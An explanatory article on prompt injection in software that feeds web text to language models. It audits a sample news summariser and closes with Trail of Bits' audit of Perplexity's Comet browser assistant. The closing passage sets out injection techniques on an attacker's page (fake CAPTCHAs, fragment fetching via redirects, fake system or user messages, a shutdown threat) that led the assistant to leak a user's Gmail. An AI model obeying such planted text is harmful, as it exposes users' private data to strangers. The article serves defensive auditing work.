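# Security audits of software that feeds articles to language models, and the sanitising of untrusted text

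## How article text reaches a language model and why the model may obey it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by repeatedly producing a likely next piece. In this way it can answer a question, translate a letter or summarise a news story. Many programs now fetch articles, emails or web pages, pass the text to an LLM and act on its output. The strangers who write that text can put instructions in it, and the model may follow those instructions as if they had come from the program's developer.

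Security researchers have called this attack prompt injection since 2022. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, ranks it first in its 2026 list for LLM applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The ranking reflects a judgement of danger rather than a count of victims, and *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports few harmful incidents so far. Planted instructions are already on the open web, but they are rare. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 planted instructions, or roughly one per 100,000 addresses.

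Developers can commission a security audit to find out whether their program has the flaw. Many also try to fix it by sanitising the text, which means changing or removing parts before the model reads it.

### One article on its way to the model

The digest service is a small example program that fetches news articles early each morning, has a model summarise them, and emails the summaries to subscribers as HTML, the markup language of web pages. One of today's articles reports that a town council has closed a bridge for repairs. The article pipeline is the chain of steps between the newspaper's server and the subscriber's inbox.

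The service begins with ordinary web programming. It first fetches the page as a file. If the connection is encrypted, the service can verify that the file came from the newspaper's server, but not who wrote each sentence. A news page may carry agency copy, advertisements and readers' comments as well as the work of the paper's own staff. Next the service parses the file into a tree of elements (headline, paragraphs, menus, scripts) and extracts the branch that looks like the article. It may include a reader's comment by mistake if the comment sits close under the last paragraph. Then it strips leftover tags, tidies the spacing and perhaps cuts a long story to a maximum length.

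After that, the service builds the prompt, which is the text the model will read. It pastes the cleaned article under a fixed line, written by the developer, that asks for a summary in three neutral sentences. The service then sends the prompt to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers, and gets a few sentences back. Finally, it inserts those sentences into an HTML template and sends the email.

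Suppose the ninth paragraph of the bridge story contains a request for any software that summarises the page to write the summary in rhyme. A human reader would ignore it. The model may well produce three rhyming lines about the bridge, and at that hour nobody sees them before they reach subscribers. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user or the developer plants instructions in content that a model reads as part of a task. The planted text is called the payload. If a subscriber typed the same request into the service's box for preferred topics, against the developer's rule about neutral sentences, that would be attempted direct prompt injection.

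Damianakis and Psounis formalise the distinction by writing the model's input as *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the developer's system prompt, *u* the user's message and *d* outside data such as documents, web pages and tool output. A model that works as intended takes instructions from *s* and *u* and treats *d* only as material. The attacker's text *x* goes into *u* in a direct injection and into part of *d* in an indirect one, and the attack succeeds if the response breaks the rules in *s* or defeats the purpose of *u*. (A jailbreak targets the model's own safety training instead, and does not require a developer's instruction to override.) The digest service is in a worse position than the formula suggests, because its developer has put the instruction and the article into a single message.

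*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) points out that failures in practice often come from harmless text that happens to look like an instruction, such as to-do notes and formatting hints. If an editor accidentally left a note in the bridge story asking for a shorter version, that note could steer the summary too.

### One sequence of tokens

A model receives its prompt as tokens, which are numbered pieces of text, each about as long as a word or part of one. Model services offer separate fields for the developer's system message, the user's message and the results of tools, and a careful developer would use them. But software on the server then joins the fields into one sequence, with special marker tokens at the borders. The model computes each new token from everything before it, so the markers separate instructions from article text only as well as the model has learned to use them.

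Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a text's style outweighed the markers labelling its role in all four models they probed. They trained small classifiers to read, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigned to each piece of text. The training data was identical web text inside different markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then wrapped real users' messages in the markers for tool output. In all four models, the text still registered as a user's message with a probability of 76 to 88%, and as tool output with at most 20%.

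Ye and colleagues also tested a task similar to the digest service's, in which an agent (a model that can use tools, here a command line) had to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload a secret file. The instruction alone succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model but one, where it succeeded in 26%. When the page also imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70%. They conclude that the models had memorised the familiar attack without learning to tell who was speaking. That seems a fair explanation of the gap, although the attacked models date from 2025 and the probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters.

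The position of an instruction also matters. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models pairs of harmless instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two ways of capitalising a field name, and changed only how the instructions arrived. The first instruction won 72 to 95% of the decided cases when both were in one message, but only 23 to 63% when they were sent as two messages. The digest service has the more favourable arrangement, with its developer's line at the top of the same message as the article, but the study tested plain conflicts rather than attacks written to win. Moving the developer's line into the system message would not reliably help. In every Qwen model (a family from the Chinese company Alibaba), an instruction placed there lost most of its conflicts with later ones, while in OpenAI's gpt-oss models it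 won most of them when the model acted at all. The developer would also rarely get a warning, since by a keyword count at most 2.92% of the decided replies to such pairs flagged or hedged the conflict.

An attacker can also forge the markers that separate parts of the model's input. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, studied tool results that contain the characters of a marker. A server setting determines whether those characters reach the model as the genuine marker token or as ordinary text. Forcing them into ordinary text cut the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four model families, but by only 8 points in the fourth, where the model recognised the forged turn from its wording. The usual setting also leaves a gap, because it does not alter the markers that surround tool output in 33 of 67 distinct configurations, which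 between them serve 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the sharing site Hugging Face. A team that runs its own model can check for this gap in an afternoon, but one that rents a model has to rely on the provider.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers new to prompt injection tend to recognise an older flaw in it, SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases. Suppose the digest service stores its articles in a database and looks them up by author, and a careless programmer builds the query by pasting the author's name between two single quotation marks. The name O'Brien then breaks the query, because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and reads the remaining letters as part of the command. An attacker can exploit this by submitting a name that contains an apostrophe followed by a command of their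 own.

The standard fix is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a query with an empty slot and sends the name separately. The database determines what the query does before the name fills the slot, so nothing in the name can change it. A reviewer can confirm by reading the code that the program does this everywhere and that those queries are therefore safe from injection.

The system message, user message and tool results have separate fields, but their contents end up in one sequence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not as "a hard security boundary".

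In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equivalent fix. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, including one with hidden text recommending the candidate. In SQL, the database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, whereas inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". He sees detecting attacks, training models to rank instructions above data, and telling the model which part is data as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one. He concludes that prompt injection may never go away in the way that SQL injection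 can.

He proposes thinking of the model as a confused deputy, an old name for a component with privileges that can be tricked into misusing them by an outsider who lacks them. An ordinary confused deputy can be repaired, but he calls a model "inherently confusable". He therefore says developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, chiefly through fixed, non-LLM limits on what the system can do after the model has read something hostile. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool for it.

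The fact that a model only predicts tokens does not prove that it could never learn to treat marked text as inert, and Ye and colleagues list this as an open problem. Their measurements support only the narrower claim that the models they examined have not learned it. David C allows for this, since he claims only "a good chance".

### What an audit does

A security audit is a commissioned examination of a system. The owner and the auditors first agree on the scope: which code, servers and model to examine, and whether the auditors may attack the live service. They draw up a threat model, which describes who might attack, what that person can control and what they could gain. For the digest service, the attacker is anyone who can get a sentence onto a page that the service fetches, and the goal may be to put a false story or a fraudulent link in every subscriber's inbox. The auditors then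 review the code, tracing the article's text through the program, partly with static analysis tools that search source code for risky patterns. They test the service by feeding it articles with planted instructions and checking the emails it produces. They report each flaw with its cause, its severity and a proposed repair, and retest after the repair.

An outsider's bug report starts from one attack that works. The outsider seldom has the source code, has agreed on no scope, and doesn't have to report on the parts that looked sound. Such a report is strong evidence that one path through a real product is open, but almost no evidence about the rest of the product. An audit examines more of the product, but only within its scope and the time allotted, and some of its findings may describe attacks that nobody has carried out in full.

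Professional standards for security audits of language-model software are recent. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* describes a new accreditation for testing LLM-based systems from CREST, a non-profit body for security firms. The accreditation sets requirements that outsiders can assess.

### The weakness entry and its pattern check

Auditors often label a finding with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of flaw that occur in software and hardware. The number for this one comes from MITRE's *CWE-1427*, whose title is "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish the input from the developer's directives. (This is the text of version 4.19.1. MITRE has since released version 5.0 of the whole catalogue, and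 the change log in CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* shows one further edit, in April 2026, to the entry's relationships.)

MITRE illustrates the weakness with a program that explains the difference between two CWE entries. The program pastes two identifiers from the user into a sentence, and the model answers. If an attacker adds to the second identifier a request for a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate, the model writes it. The fix takes a few lines of code. Before building the prompt, the program checks each input against the pattern `^CWE-\d+$`, meaning the letters CWE, a hyphen, one or more digits and nothing else, and stops if either doesn't match.

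This works completely because the programmer can describe every legitimate input in advance, and no string that fits the description is an instruction. The digest service has a few such inputs, including dates, language codes and article numbers, and its developer should check them this way.

No pattern defines valid article text, because legitimate prose may contain any sentence, including commands. Recipes consist mostly of instructions, court reports quote orders, and a story about prompt injection may print a payload in full. A pattern loose enough to accept legitimate articles would therefore also accept attacks. Rejecting known bad phrases fails too because, as David C observes, there are endless ways to reword an attack. Damianakis and Psounis point out that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>250</sup> sequences of 50 tokens. Only a tiny fraction of these would work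 as attacks, but nobody can list them all.

In a note on when to use the entry's number, MITRE warns that if a program builds prompts from third-party sources that it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection", the root cause may be a different weakness. This advice is hard to apply to the digest service, whose whole job is to read third-party sources. The developer cannot exclude the articles, and can only decide how much the model's output is allowed to do after the model has read them.

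Before that, the developer can sanitise, mark or screen the text. Sanitising changes or removes parts of it, for example by deleting the invisible comments in a web page. Marking leaves the text in place but labels or transforms it so that the model can recognise it as data. Screening uses a classifier to accept or reject the text as a whole, and would keep the bridge story out of the digest.

MITRE rates "proper sanitization of user-controllable input" as highly effective. In the same recommendation, it tells developers to identify the input as untrusted, which is marking. It gives only a moderate rating to a separate recommendation, to build prompts that set input apart from the developer's text. David C doubts that any of this can remove the flaw, and Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that prompt injection can only be contained. These views conflict partly because they concern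 different kinds of input. MITRE's worked example of a fix concerns an identifier, for which the high rating is plainly deserved, while the NCSC's example is a CV. MITRE's entry has no example in which sanitising free prose removes the flaw. Supporting the high rating for prose would require measuring how many payloads still work after a given treatment and how much of a legitimate article the treatment destroys.

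MITRE advises testers to repeat each test case several times, because a model's output varies from run to run, and to run the tests again whenever the model or its weights change. A clean retest of the digest service in March is therefore weak evidence about the same code in June if the provider has replaced the model in between.

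## Auditing the source code of a news summariser

The core of the digest service is 21 lines of JavaScript. In the listing below, `parser` reads a news feed (a machine-readable list of a newspaper's latest stories), and `extractArticle` parses a page, picks out the article and strips its tags. The listing leaves out error handling and the box for preferred topics.

```
 1  const feed = await parser.parseURL(FEED_URL);
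 2  let html = "";
 3  for (const item of feed.items) {
 4    const page = await (await fetch(item.link)).text();
 5    const art = extractArticle(page);  // title, byline, description, body
 6    const story = [art.title, art.byline, art.description, art.body]
 7      .join("\n").slice(0, 20000);
 8    const reply = await client.chat.completions.create({
 9      model: MODEL,
10      messages: [{
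11        role: "user",
12        content: "Summarise this article in three neutral sentences.\n\n" + story
13      }]
14    });
15    const summary = reply.choices[0].message.content;
16    await db.query("INSERT INTO digests (link, summary) VALUES ($1, $2)",
17      [item.link, summary]);
18    html += `<h2><a href="${item.link}">${item.title}</a></h2>
19      <p>${summary}</p>`;
20  }
21  await sendMail({ to: subscribers, subject: "Today's digest", html });
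```

An auditor checks a summariser's code by taint analysis. Text is tainted if it enters the program at a source, a point where outsiders supply data, and so is anything the program computes from it. The auditor follows tainted data through the code until it reaches either an operation that makes it harmless or a sink, where it can do damage. Static analysis tools do the same across thousands of files. They work from lists of known sources, sinks and cleaning operations, so they miss any path that starts or ends at a point not on those lists.

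### Who can write into the prompt

All outside text enters the listing at line 1 or line 4, but different people control different parts of it.

| Text | Enters at | Who can write it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story title in the feed | line 1 | the paper, or an agency whose items it reprints | straight into the email (line 18) |
| Story link in the feed | line 1 | the same | the service's own fetch (line 4), the database, the email |
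| Headline and byline on the page | line 4 | staff, agencies, outside contributors | the prompt |
| Page description, invisible to readers | line 4 | staff, or the paper's publishing software | the prompt |
| Article body | line 4 | staff, agencies, advertisers, anyone the story quotes | the prompt |
| Reader comments | line 4, if the extractor mistakes them for the article | anyone with an account on the paper's site | the prompt |

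The last row largely determines how serious the problem is. If the extractor always removes comments, an attacker has to get words into a newspaper's own articles, which is possible (people in the news are quoted verbatim) but takes some effort. If comments get through, the attacker needs only a free account to post one. The auditor can check this by running `extractArticle` on saved pages where comments closely follow the last paragraph and searching the result for the comments' text.

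The story link exposes a flaw that would exist even without a language model. Line 4 fetches whatever address the feed supplies, so a hostile feed could supply the address of a machine inside the company's network. The service would then read a private page, summarise it and email the summary to every subscriber. This flaw is called server-side request forgery. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same flaw in Markdownify, a tool that converts web pages into a simple text format for language models. Its code at first checked only that the address was not empty. A contributor then restricted it to web addresses outside private network ranges, but a user soon pointed out that attackers could still get round the new check.

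Lines 6 and 7 join the four page fields into one string, and line 12 appends that string to the developer's instruction. Most such programs do this, according to *PromptShield* (2025), a paper on detecting injections. Between the page and the prompt, `extractArticle` removes tags and `slice` limits the length, but neither would remove an instruction written in ordinary words. An instruction in any of the four fields can therefore reach the prompt, which is the weakness MITRE catalogues as CWE-1427.

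### From the model's reply to the inbox

The auditor must next decide whether the model's reply on line 15 is tainted. For an ordinary function, the auditor can read the code to see whether the output depends on the input. A model has no such code to read, but a useful summary must contain information from the article, so the auditor should treat the reply as tainted.

Lines 16 and 17 store the summary through a parameterised query, so it cannot alter the database command. But if the developer later adds a weekly round-up that has the model summarise the week's stored summaries, any payload that survived the first summary will enter a second prompt. A reviewer might mistake the table it comes from for the service's own trustworthy data.

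The more urgent problem is on line 19, which pastes the summary into HTML without escaping it. Escaping replaces characters such as the angle bracket with codes that a mail program displays as plain text. `extractArticle` strips the article's tags, but a payload in plain English can still get the model to add a link and write the tags itself. The text therefore has to be cleaned again after the model call. Line 18 also fails to escape the feed's title, which goes into the email without passing through the model.

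The auditor should record that the model in the listing has no tools, because this limits what an attacker can gain. If the developer adds a tool, for instance to fetch background pages, every argument the model passes to it becomes another sink. Shi and colleagues collected 53 reported flaws in servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and classed 81% of them as taint-style, meaning that untrusted input reached a dangerous operation without adequate checks.

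OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, a checklist for web software, already covers most of this. Under version 5.0 (2025), reviewers verify that a program encodes output to suit the place where it will appear, allows only safe kinds of address in links, and uses parameterised queries or an equivalent. The listing meets only the third requirement. OWASP's guidance for LLM applications also recommends that developers treat the model like any other user and validate its replies before passing them on. A reviewer who followed that advice would flag line 19, even without knowing how injection works.

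### What GitHub's query flags

CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis engine, runs checks called queries. In July 2026, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* announced a query for JavaScript and TypeScript that detects when "untrusted, user-provided values" flow into a model's system prompt. The release also added more functions from the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google software development kits to the list of sinks.

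CodeQL's documentation page *System prompt injection* gives the query a severity of "error", a security severity of 7.8 out of 10 and a precision of "high", and tags it with CWE-1427. The query belongs to CodeQL's standard JavaScript suite, so many projects will run it without choosing to. Precision here is an estimate of how many of the query's alerts are genuine, and doesn't measure how many flaws the query misses.

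In GitHub's example, a web application takes a persona from the visitor's request and pastes it into the system message, so a visitor can rewrite the developer's rules. GitHub recommends moving the value into a message with the "user" role. If the value must influence the system prompt, the program should check it against a fixed list of permitted values (pirate, teacher and poet in the example). The query treats tool descriptions the same way, because a model also reads those as the developer's words.

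For the digest service, it matters most whether CodeQL counts text fetched from the web as a source. CodeQL groups sources into threat models. The `remote` model, which covers data arriving in requests to a program, is on by default. Articles fall under a separate model, `response`, which covers what a program receives in reply to its own requests. In a June 2025 discussion of a proposed change to CodeQL, GeekMasher (2025), a member of the project, wrote that JavaScript "has disabled response models by default". That remark is a year older than the query, but GitHub's announcement of version 2.26.0 mentions no change to the setting.

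The query should raise no alert on the listing. The article probably doesn't count as untrusted, and even if it did, it goes into a user-role message, which isn't one of the query's sinks. Defaults change between versions, so an auditor with access to the tool should confirm this by scanning a small file with a known flow from `fetch` to a system prompt.

An auditor can easily close the first gap by switching on the `response` group or declaring extra sources by hand. CodeQL's *Customizing Library Models for JavaScript* explains how to declare sources in a short configuration file, where the label `remote` marks a function's data as untrusted. For the digest service, the file would list the feed parser and the page fetch.

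The second gap is in the advice. Suppose an earlier version of the service had put both the fixed instruction and the article into a system message, and the auditor had declared the article as a source. CodeQL would raise an alert. If the developer followed the recommendation by leaving the instruction in the system message and moving the article into a user-role message, the alert would disappear, because tainted text would no longer reach a system prompt. However, the model would still receive the instruction and the article in one sequence of tokens, and the article could still steer it.

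The article may even steer the model more easily after GitHub's fix, given that the Qwen models Laddha and colleagues tested often followed later instructions over the system message. The roles also don't match. The article is outside data, *d* in the notation of Damianakis and Psounis, but the fix moves it from the system prompt *s* to the user's message *u*, where the model has been trained to look for requests.

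None of this makes GitHub's advice wrong for its intended case, in which a visitor types a persona. That visitor is a user, so the user role gives the text the authority it should have. A newspaper article should have no authority. GitHub's corrected example also includes an instruction never to follow other instructions in the persona, but the model may not follow that instruction, just as it may not follow any other. The list of permitted values would work, as MITRE's pattern check does, but a news summariser can't use one because nobody can list the permitted articles.

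The PHP analyser Psalm raises its *TaintedLlmPrompt* warning whenever user-controlled input can reach an LLM prompt, whatever the role of the message, so a developer could not avoid the warning by changing the role. However, every chatbot passes its users' words to a prompt, so the warning will also appear on programs that are working as designed.

### A warning on a real feed reader

Some scanners count feeds as untrusted. In June 2026 the security company Snyk scanned "feed", a skill, or package of instructions and scripts that an AI agent can load. Snyk's *Security Audit* (2026) lists one issue, a medium-risk exposure to third-party content (code W011). According to the audit, a script named `fetch-feeds.rb` downloads feeds from public addresses, extracts each item's title and its description or summary, and passes them into the model's context for analysis. The feeds come from security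 sites, including Snyk's own.

Snyk's finding covers the source-to-prompt half of the audit above, and it looks correct. It is also close to a description of what the skill is for. Any program that reads feeds with a model has this path, so the warning would apply equally to careful and careless feed readers. The finding doesn't mention what happens to the model's output, or any attempt to plant an instruction. It gives a developer a place to start looking, but whether the "medium" rating is too high or too low depends on the sinks.

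### Tools that start from the model's output

Most scanners miss the path from a model's reply to a sink. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) state in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* that established tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep do not recognise the reply as a source of taint. Treating every reply as tainted would close this gap but raise many false alarms. The researchers took 353 pairs of a prompt input and a sink from 62 Python files that contained a dangerous operation. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the input could reach the sink through the model, and concluded that this was possible for 110 pairs. A tool that flagged every pair would therefore be right only 31% of the time.

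Their own method has two stages. The first discards inputs that appear to have no effect on the model's output, using labels that Xu and colleagues developed on 9,083 input-output pairs from 4,154 files. In the second, another model reads the code and judges whether the reply reaches the sink. Of the cases the two stages flagged, 98% were real, and they found 87% of all real cases.

This study offers only limited reassurance about the digest service. Of the 43 pairs in which the model produced a general summary, only one reached a dangerous sink, but the sinks in the test were operations such as running code, querying a database and fetching an address. They did not include HTML or email, so line 19 would not have counted. The labels also come from ordinary inputs, which a model had invented to fit each program. A model that ignores harmless text may not ignore text written to be noticed,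 and the reviewers judged 7 of the 49 pairs labelled "ignored" to be exploitable.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same starting point at scale. It gives an existing Python analyser a list of 97 functions that return a model's reply and 236 sinks, and looks for paths between them. A model (DeepSeek-V3) then discards paths where the prompt is fixed text that no outsider can influence, and paths where the program adequately checks the reply on the way.

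TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws. He and colleagues then ran it on 4,772 open-source projects and reported 101 paths in 75 of them. Their breakdown of results for the same projects gives somewhat different figures: 78 of 114 alerts were genuine, so roughly one in three was false. They sent 40 reports to developers, who had confirmed 7 and fixed 5 by publication. Those 7 confirmations are much less evidence than 101 paths, though silence from a volunteer maintainer proves little either way.

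Most of those paths (74) ended in running code or commands, and only two ended in an email. That distribution partly reflects which sinks were on the list. The tool works only on Python, so it could not read the listing. Its second step uses a language model to review code, and Lin (2025) warns in *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* that text in the code, such as a deceptive comment, can mislead such a model.

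AgentFuzz, presented in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead runs the program on large numbers of generated inputs, a technique called fuzzing. It first uses static analysis to locate the sinks. A model then writes prompts that seem likely to lead the agent to each sink, and the tool rewrites the most promising ones according to how close they came. When a prompt reaches a sink, the tool inserts a harmless test, such as a command to print the number 1, and checks whether the test reaches the sink too.

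Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents containing 828 sinks in total, allowing five minutes per sink. It reported 34 flaws in 14 agents, and manual checks confirmed that all 34 were exploitable. An older static analysis tool found 10 of the same flaws and raised 332 false alarms. The reports had led to 23 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, according to the paper's abstract, or 27 according to a later section.

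In 14 of the 34 cases, the harmless test worked at once, but a harmful command needed extra wording to bypass the model's instructions or safety training. Some developers had relied on such instructions as their defence. Microsoft's TaskWeaver agent, for example, instructed its model to reject requests with potential security risks. Liu and colleagues report that this kind of defence is not hard to bypass.

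Liu and colleagues reviewed 83 randomly chosen sinks that AgentFuzz had passed as safe and found that one was vulnerable. Of the others, 78 handled data that no outsider could control, and 4 had strict checks in front of them. In the vulnerable case, the agent stored the payload during one exchange and only used it in the next, much as the digest service's database could carry a payload into a weekly round-up.

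He and colleagues also ran AgentFuzz on their 35 known flaws, where it found 7 and TaintP2X found 27. AgentFuzz could not run many of the programs, so these counts are not a fair ranking of the two tools. Static analysis can cover thousands of projects but raises false alarms, while a fuzzer produces proof but only for programs it can start and interact with. In the AgentFuzz experiments, the attacker was a user typing into the agent's own interface. None of the comparable tools here plants its prompts in a news article, so the auditor has to build that test.

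### Planting a harmless instruction

The digest service needs two tests, because one part of the path is predictable and the other isn't.

The code after line 15 always gives the same result for the same input, so one run is enough to test it. The auditor replaces the model's reply with a fixed sentence that contains a bold tag, runs the service and opens the email. If a word appears in bold, line 19 does not escape its input.

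The model's behaviour is unpredictable, so the auditor tests it. The auditor saves a copy of the bridge story, adds a sentence asking any software that summarises the page to include an invented word, and serves the copy from a test server. The word is harmless, easy to search for with a script, and would never appear in a summary by accident. The auditor also runs the unaltered story as a control, and decides beforehand how to count a summary in which the model mentions the request without following it ("the page also contains a note asking for...").

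Testing the complete service takes longer than testing the model alone, but it is worth doing because extraction, truncation and the wording of the developer's instruction all affect the outcome of an attack. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) covers 143,745 queries in eight settings, including 37 real-world applications, and reports that the real applications were more vulnerable than those commonly used in research.

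The model's output varies between runs, so the auditor has to repeat the test and report the attack success rate with an error margin. If the marker appears in 6 of 20 summaries, the best estimate of that rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval (by the exact binomial method) of about 12% to 54%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the attack can succeed.

Clean results are harder to interpret. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of seeing no success in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

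*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

After 20 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate at which the service obeys the planted sentence is 1 − 0.05<sup>0.05</sup> ≈ 0.139. A service that obeyed it 14% of the time would pass a 20-run test about once in 20 attempts. The bound is 3% after 100 clean runs, and getting it below 1% takes 299 runs. The approximation 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of clean runs, gives 15%, 3% and 1%.

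The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the service or the model provider caches replies, 300 identical requests may amount to one run, and the auditor has to switch the cache off or vary the input. Varying the input is a good idea anyway, because 300 runs with one sentence test only that sentence. The auditor might use 10 articles with 5 different wordings each and run every combination 6 times, for 300 runs in total. If all of them are clean, the 1% bound applies to the average over the mix, but an attacker will use whichever wording works best. Each combination had only 6 runs, and 6 clean runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%.

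Even a true success rate of 1% may be too high. An attacker who can post comments under 100 stories would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>), and one success reaches every subscriber. The tests are cheap. AgentFuzz used an average of 0.69 million tokens per agent, which Liu and colleagues price at no more than $6.90.

### Writing up the finding

An audit report describes each flaw in the same format, so the developer can reproduce the flaw and a later auditor can check the fix. The main finding on the digest service might read as follows. The test results are invented.

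| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Text on a news page can place links and false statements in subscribers' email |
| Location | Lines 4 to 12 (page text enters the prompt); lines 15 to 19 (the model's reply enters the email without escaping) |
| Precondition | The attacker has a reader account on the newspaper's site, and the extractor mistakes the first comment for article text, as it did on the saved bridge story |
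| Evidence | A planted comment put the marker into 6 of 20 summaries (30%; 95% interval 12 to 54%). The marker appeared in 0 of 20 control runs. A fixed reply containing a bold tag produced bold text in the email |
| Severity | High. One comment can reach every subscriber under the service's name, and nobody reads the digest before it goes out. The model has no tools, and the prompt holds no private data |
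| Fix | Escape the title and the summary on lines 18 and 19. Allow only links to the newspaper's own site. Hold back any summary that contains a web address. Exclude the comment section before extraction |
| Retest | Fixed reply: one run, which must show the tag as plain text. Marker: 300 runs over 10 articles and 5 wordings, reported as a rate. Repeat both after any change to the code, and the marker test after any change of model |

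The auditor tested the two halves of the path separately. The marker test shows that a stranger can influence the summary, and the fixed reply shows that the email will render whatever the summary contains. Neither test sent anyone a fraudulent link, so the report should state that the auditor has not demonstrated the complete attack. The remaining step is for the model to write a link when asked, which the auditor can test on an account with no real subscribers.

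Three of the four fixes are ordinary code that a reviewer can verify by reading it. The rule about web addresses is needed even when the program escapes its output, because many mail programs turn a bare address into a clickable link. A three-sentence news summary rarely needs a web address. The developer may also want to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in the article. This is harmless and may lower the rate at which the model follows them, but the auditor should not accept it as the fix, given how the same approach fared in the agents that Liu and colleagues tested.

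The developer is most likely to dispute the severity rating. GitHub's 7.8 and Snyk's "medium" don't help much, because GitHub and Snyk assign them to a type of path before anyone has examined where a particular path leads. The digest service would deserve a lower rating if an editor approved each issue, and a much higher one if the model could send messages or read subscribers' records. The auditor therefore explains the rating, so that the developer can see which change in the service would alter it.

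After the fixes, a payload in the body of an article can still make the model write, in three neutral sentences, that the bridge has collapsed. Escaping will not alter those sentences because they contain no links or markup. The report should list this as a remaining risk, with its own measured rate, and the owner of the service has to decide whether to accept it or have someone read the digest before it goes out.

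## The audit of the Comet browser before its launch

The model in the digest service has no tools, so a payload can only change what it writes. The sidebar assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has far more power. It can read the open page and the browsing history, and it can operate the browser much as a person would. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the assistant before the launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, which the firm published in February 2026, describes the audit of April 2025. The auditors built five exploits, or working demonstrations of an attack. In each one, the attacker obtained emails from a user's Gmail account after the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page.

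### From a map of data flows to a set of tests

The auditors began with a threat model based on TRAIL, their firm's procedure. They divided the system into two trust zones (groups of components with the same level of trust). One zone was the user's computer, with its browser profiles, browsing data and cookies (small files that let a website recognise a logged-in user). The other was Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions.

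They then looked for ways data could pass between the zones, and found that it passed through the assistant's tools, which could fetch the content of a web address, control the browser and search its history. They used the source-to-sink tracing described in the previous section, but applied it to a whole product instead of 21 lines of code.

The tools that open web addresses are enough for an attacker to steal a user's private data. They can load a stranger's page for the model, and they can also load private pages because the browser is logged in to the user's accounts. They can send data out too, since the server at any address receives whatever text the address contains. The auditors therefore only had to find wording for a page that would make the model open a private site and send what it found there to the attacker.

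### Four ways to word the request

The auditors found four techniques that worked, and several worked better in combination.

In summarisation instructions, the attacker disguises commands as advice on how to summarise a particular page. The assistant often followed them, probably because they looked like part of the job the user had just given it. With a fake security mechanism, the attacker presents the harmful step as a check the assistant has to pass, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to tell people from programs).

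Fake system instructions and fake user requests imitate the layout of a message from the developer or the user. The published examples use an invented layout, written in ordinary characters without forged marker tokens, and the assistant still acted on them. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the style of a text can influence a model more than the markers around it.

| Exploit | Techniques | Pretext on the attacker's page |
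|---|---|---|
| Fake CAPTCHA | Fake security mechanism | An abuse check requires the text of another page |
| Fragments | Summarisation instructions | The article is in pieces, which the assistant must fetch and join |
| Fragments with a threat | Summarisation instructions, fake system instructions | The same, plus a warning that the assistant may be shut down for poor performance |
| Security validator | Fake security mechanism, fake system instructions | A new policy requires a check of the page before any summary |
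| User impersonation | Fake user request, summarisation instructions | The user meant a different page, and permits the assistant to share private data with that site |

The exploits prove that the attacks were possible, but Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so a reader can't tell whether an attacker would have needed one visitor or fifty to succeed.

### From "summarise this page" to a lost inbox

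The simple fragments exploit uses only one technique. A user opens the attacker's page and asks for a summary. The attacker has written on the page that its full text is split into three pieces at numbered addresses on the same site, and that a summariser has to collect and combine them. The request is unusual but plausible, since many news sites split long articles over several pages.

The assistant opens the first address. The attacker's server responds with an ordinary web redirect that sends the browser to Gmail. Because the user is logged in, Gmail returns the user's emails, and the assistant treats them as the first piece of the article. It fetches the other two pieces, then follows the page's instructions to open one more address on the attacker's site, with the text of the pieces included in the address. The attacker's server extracts the emails from that address.

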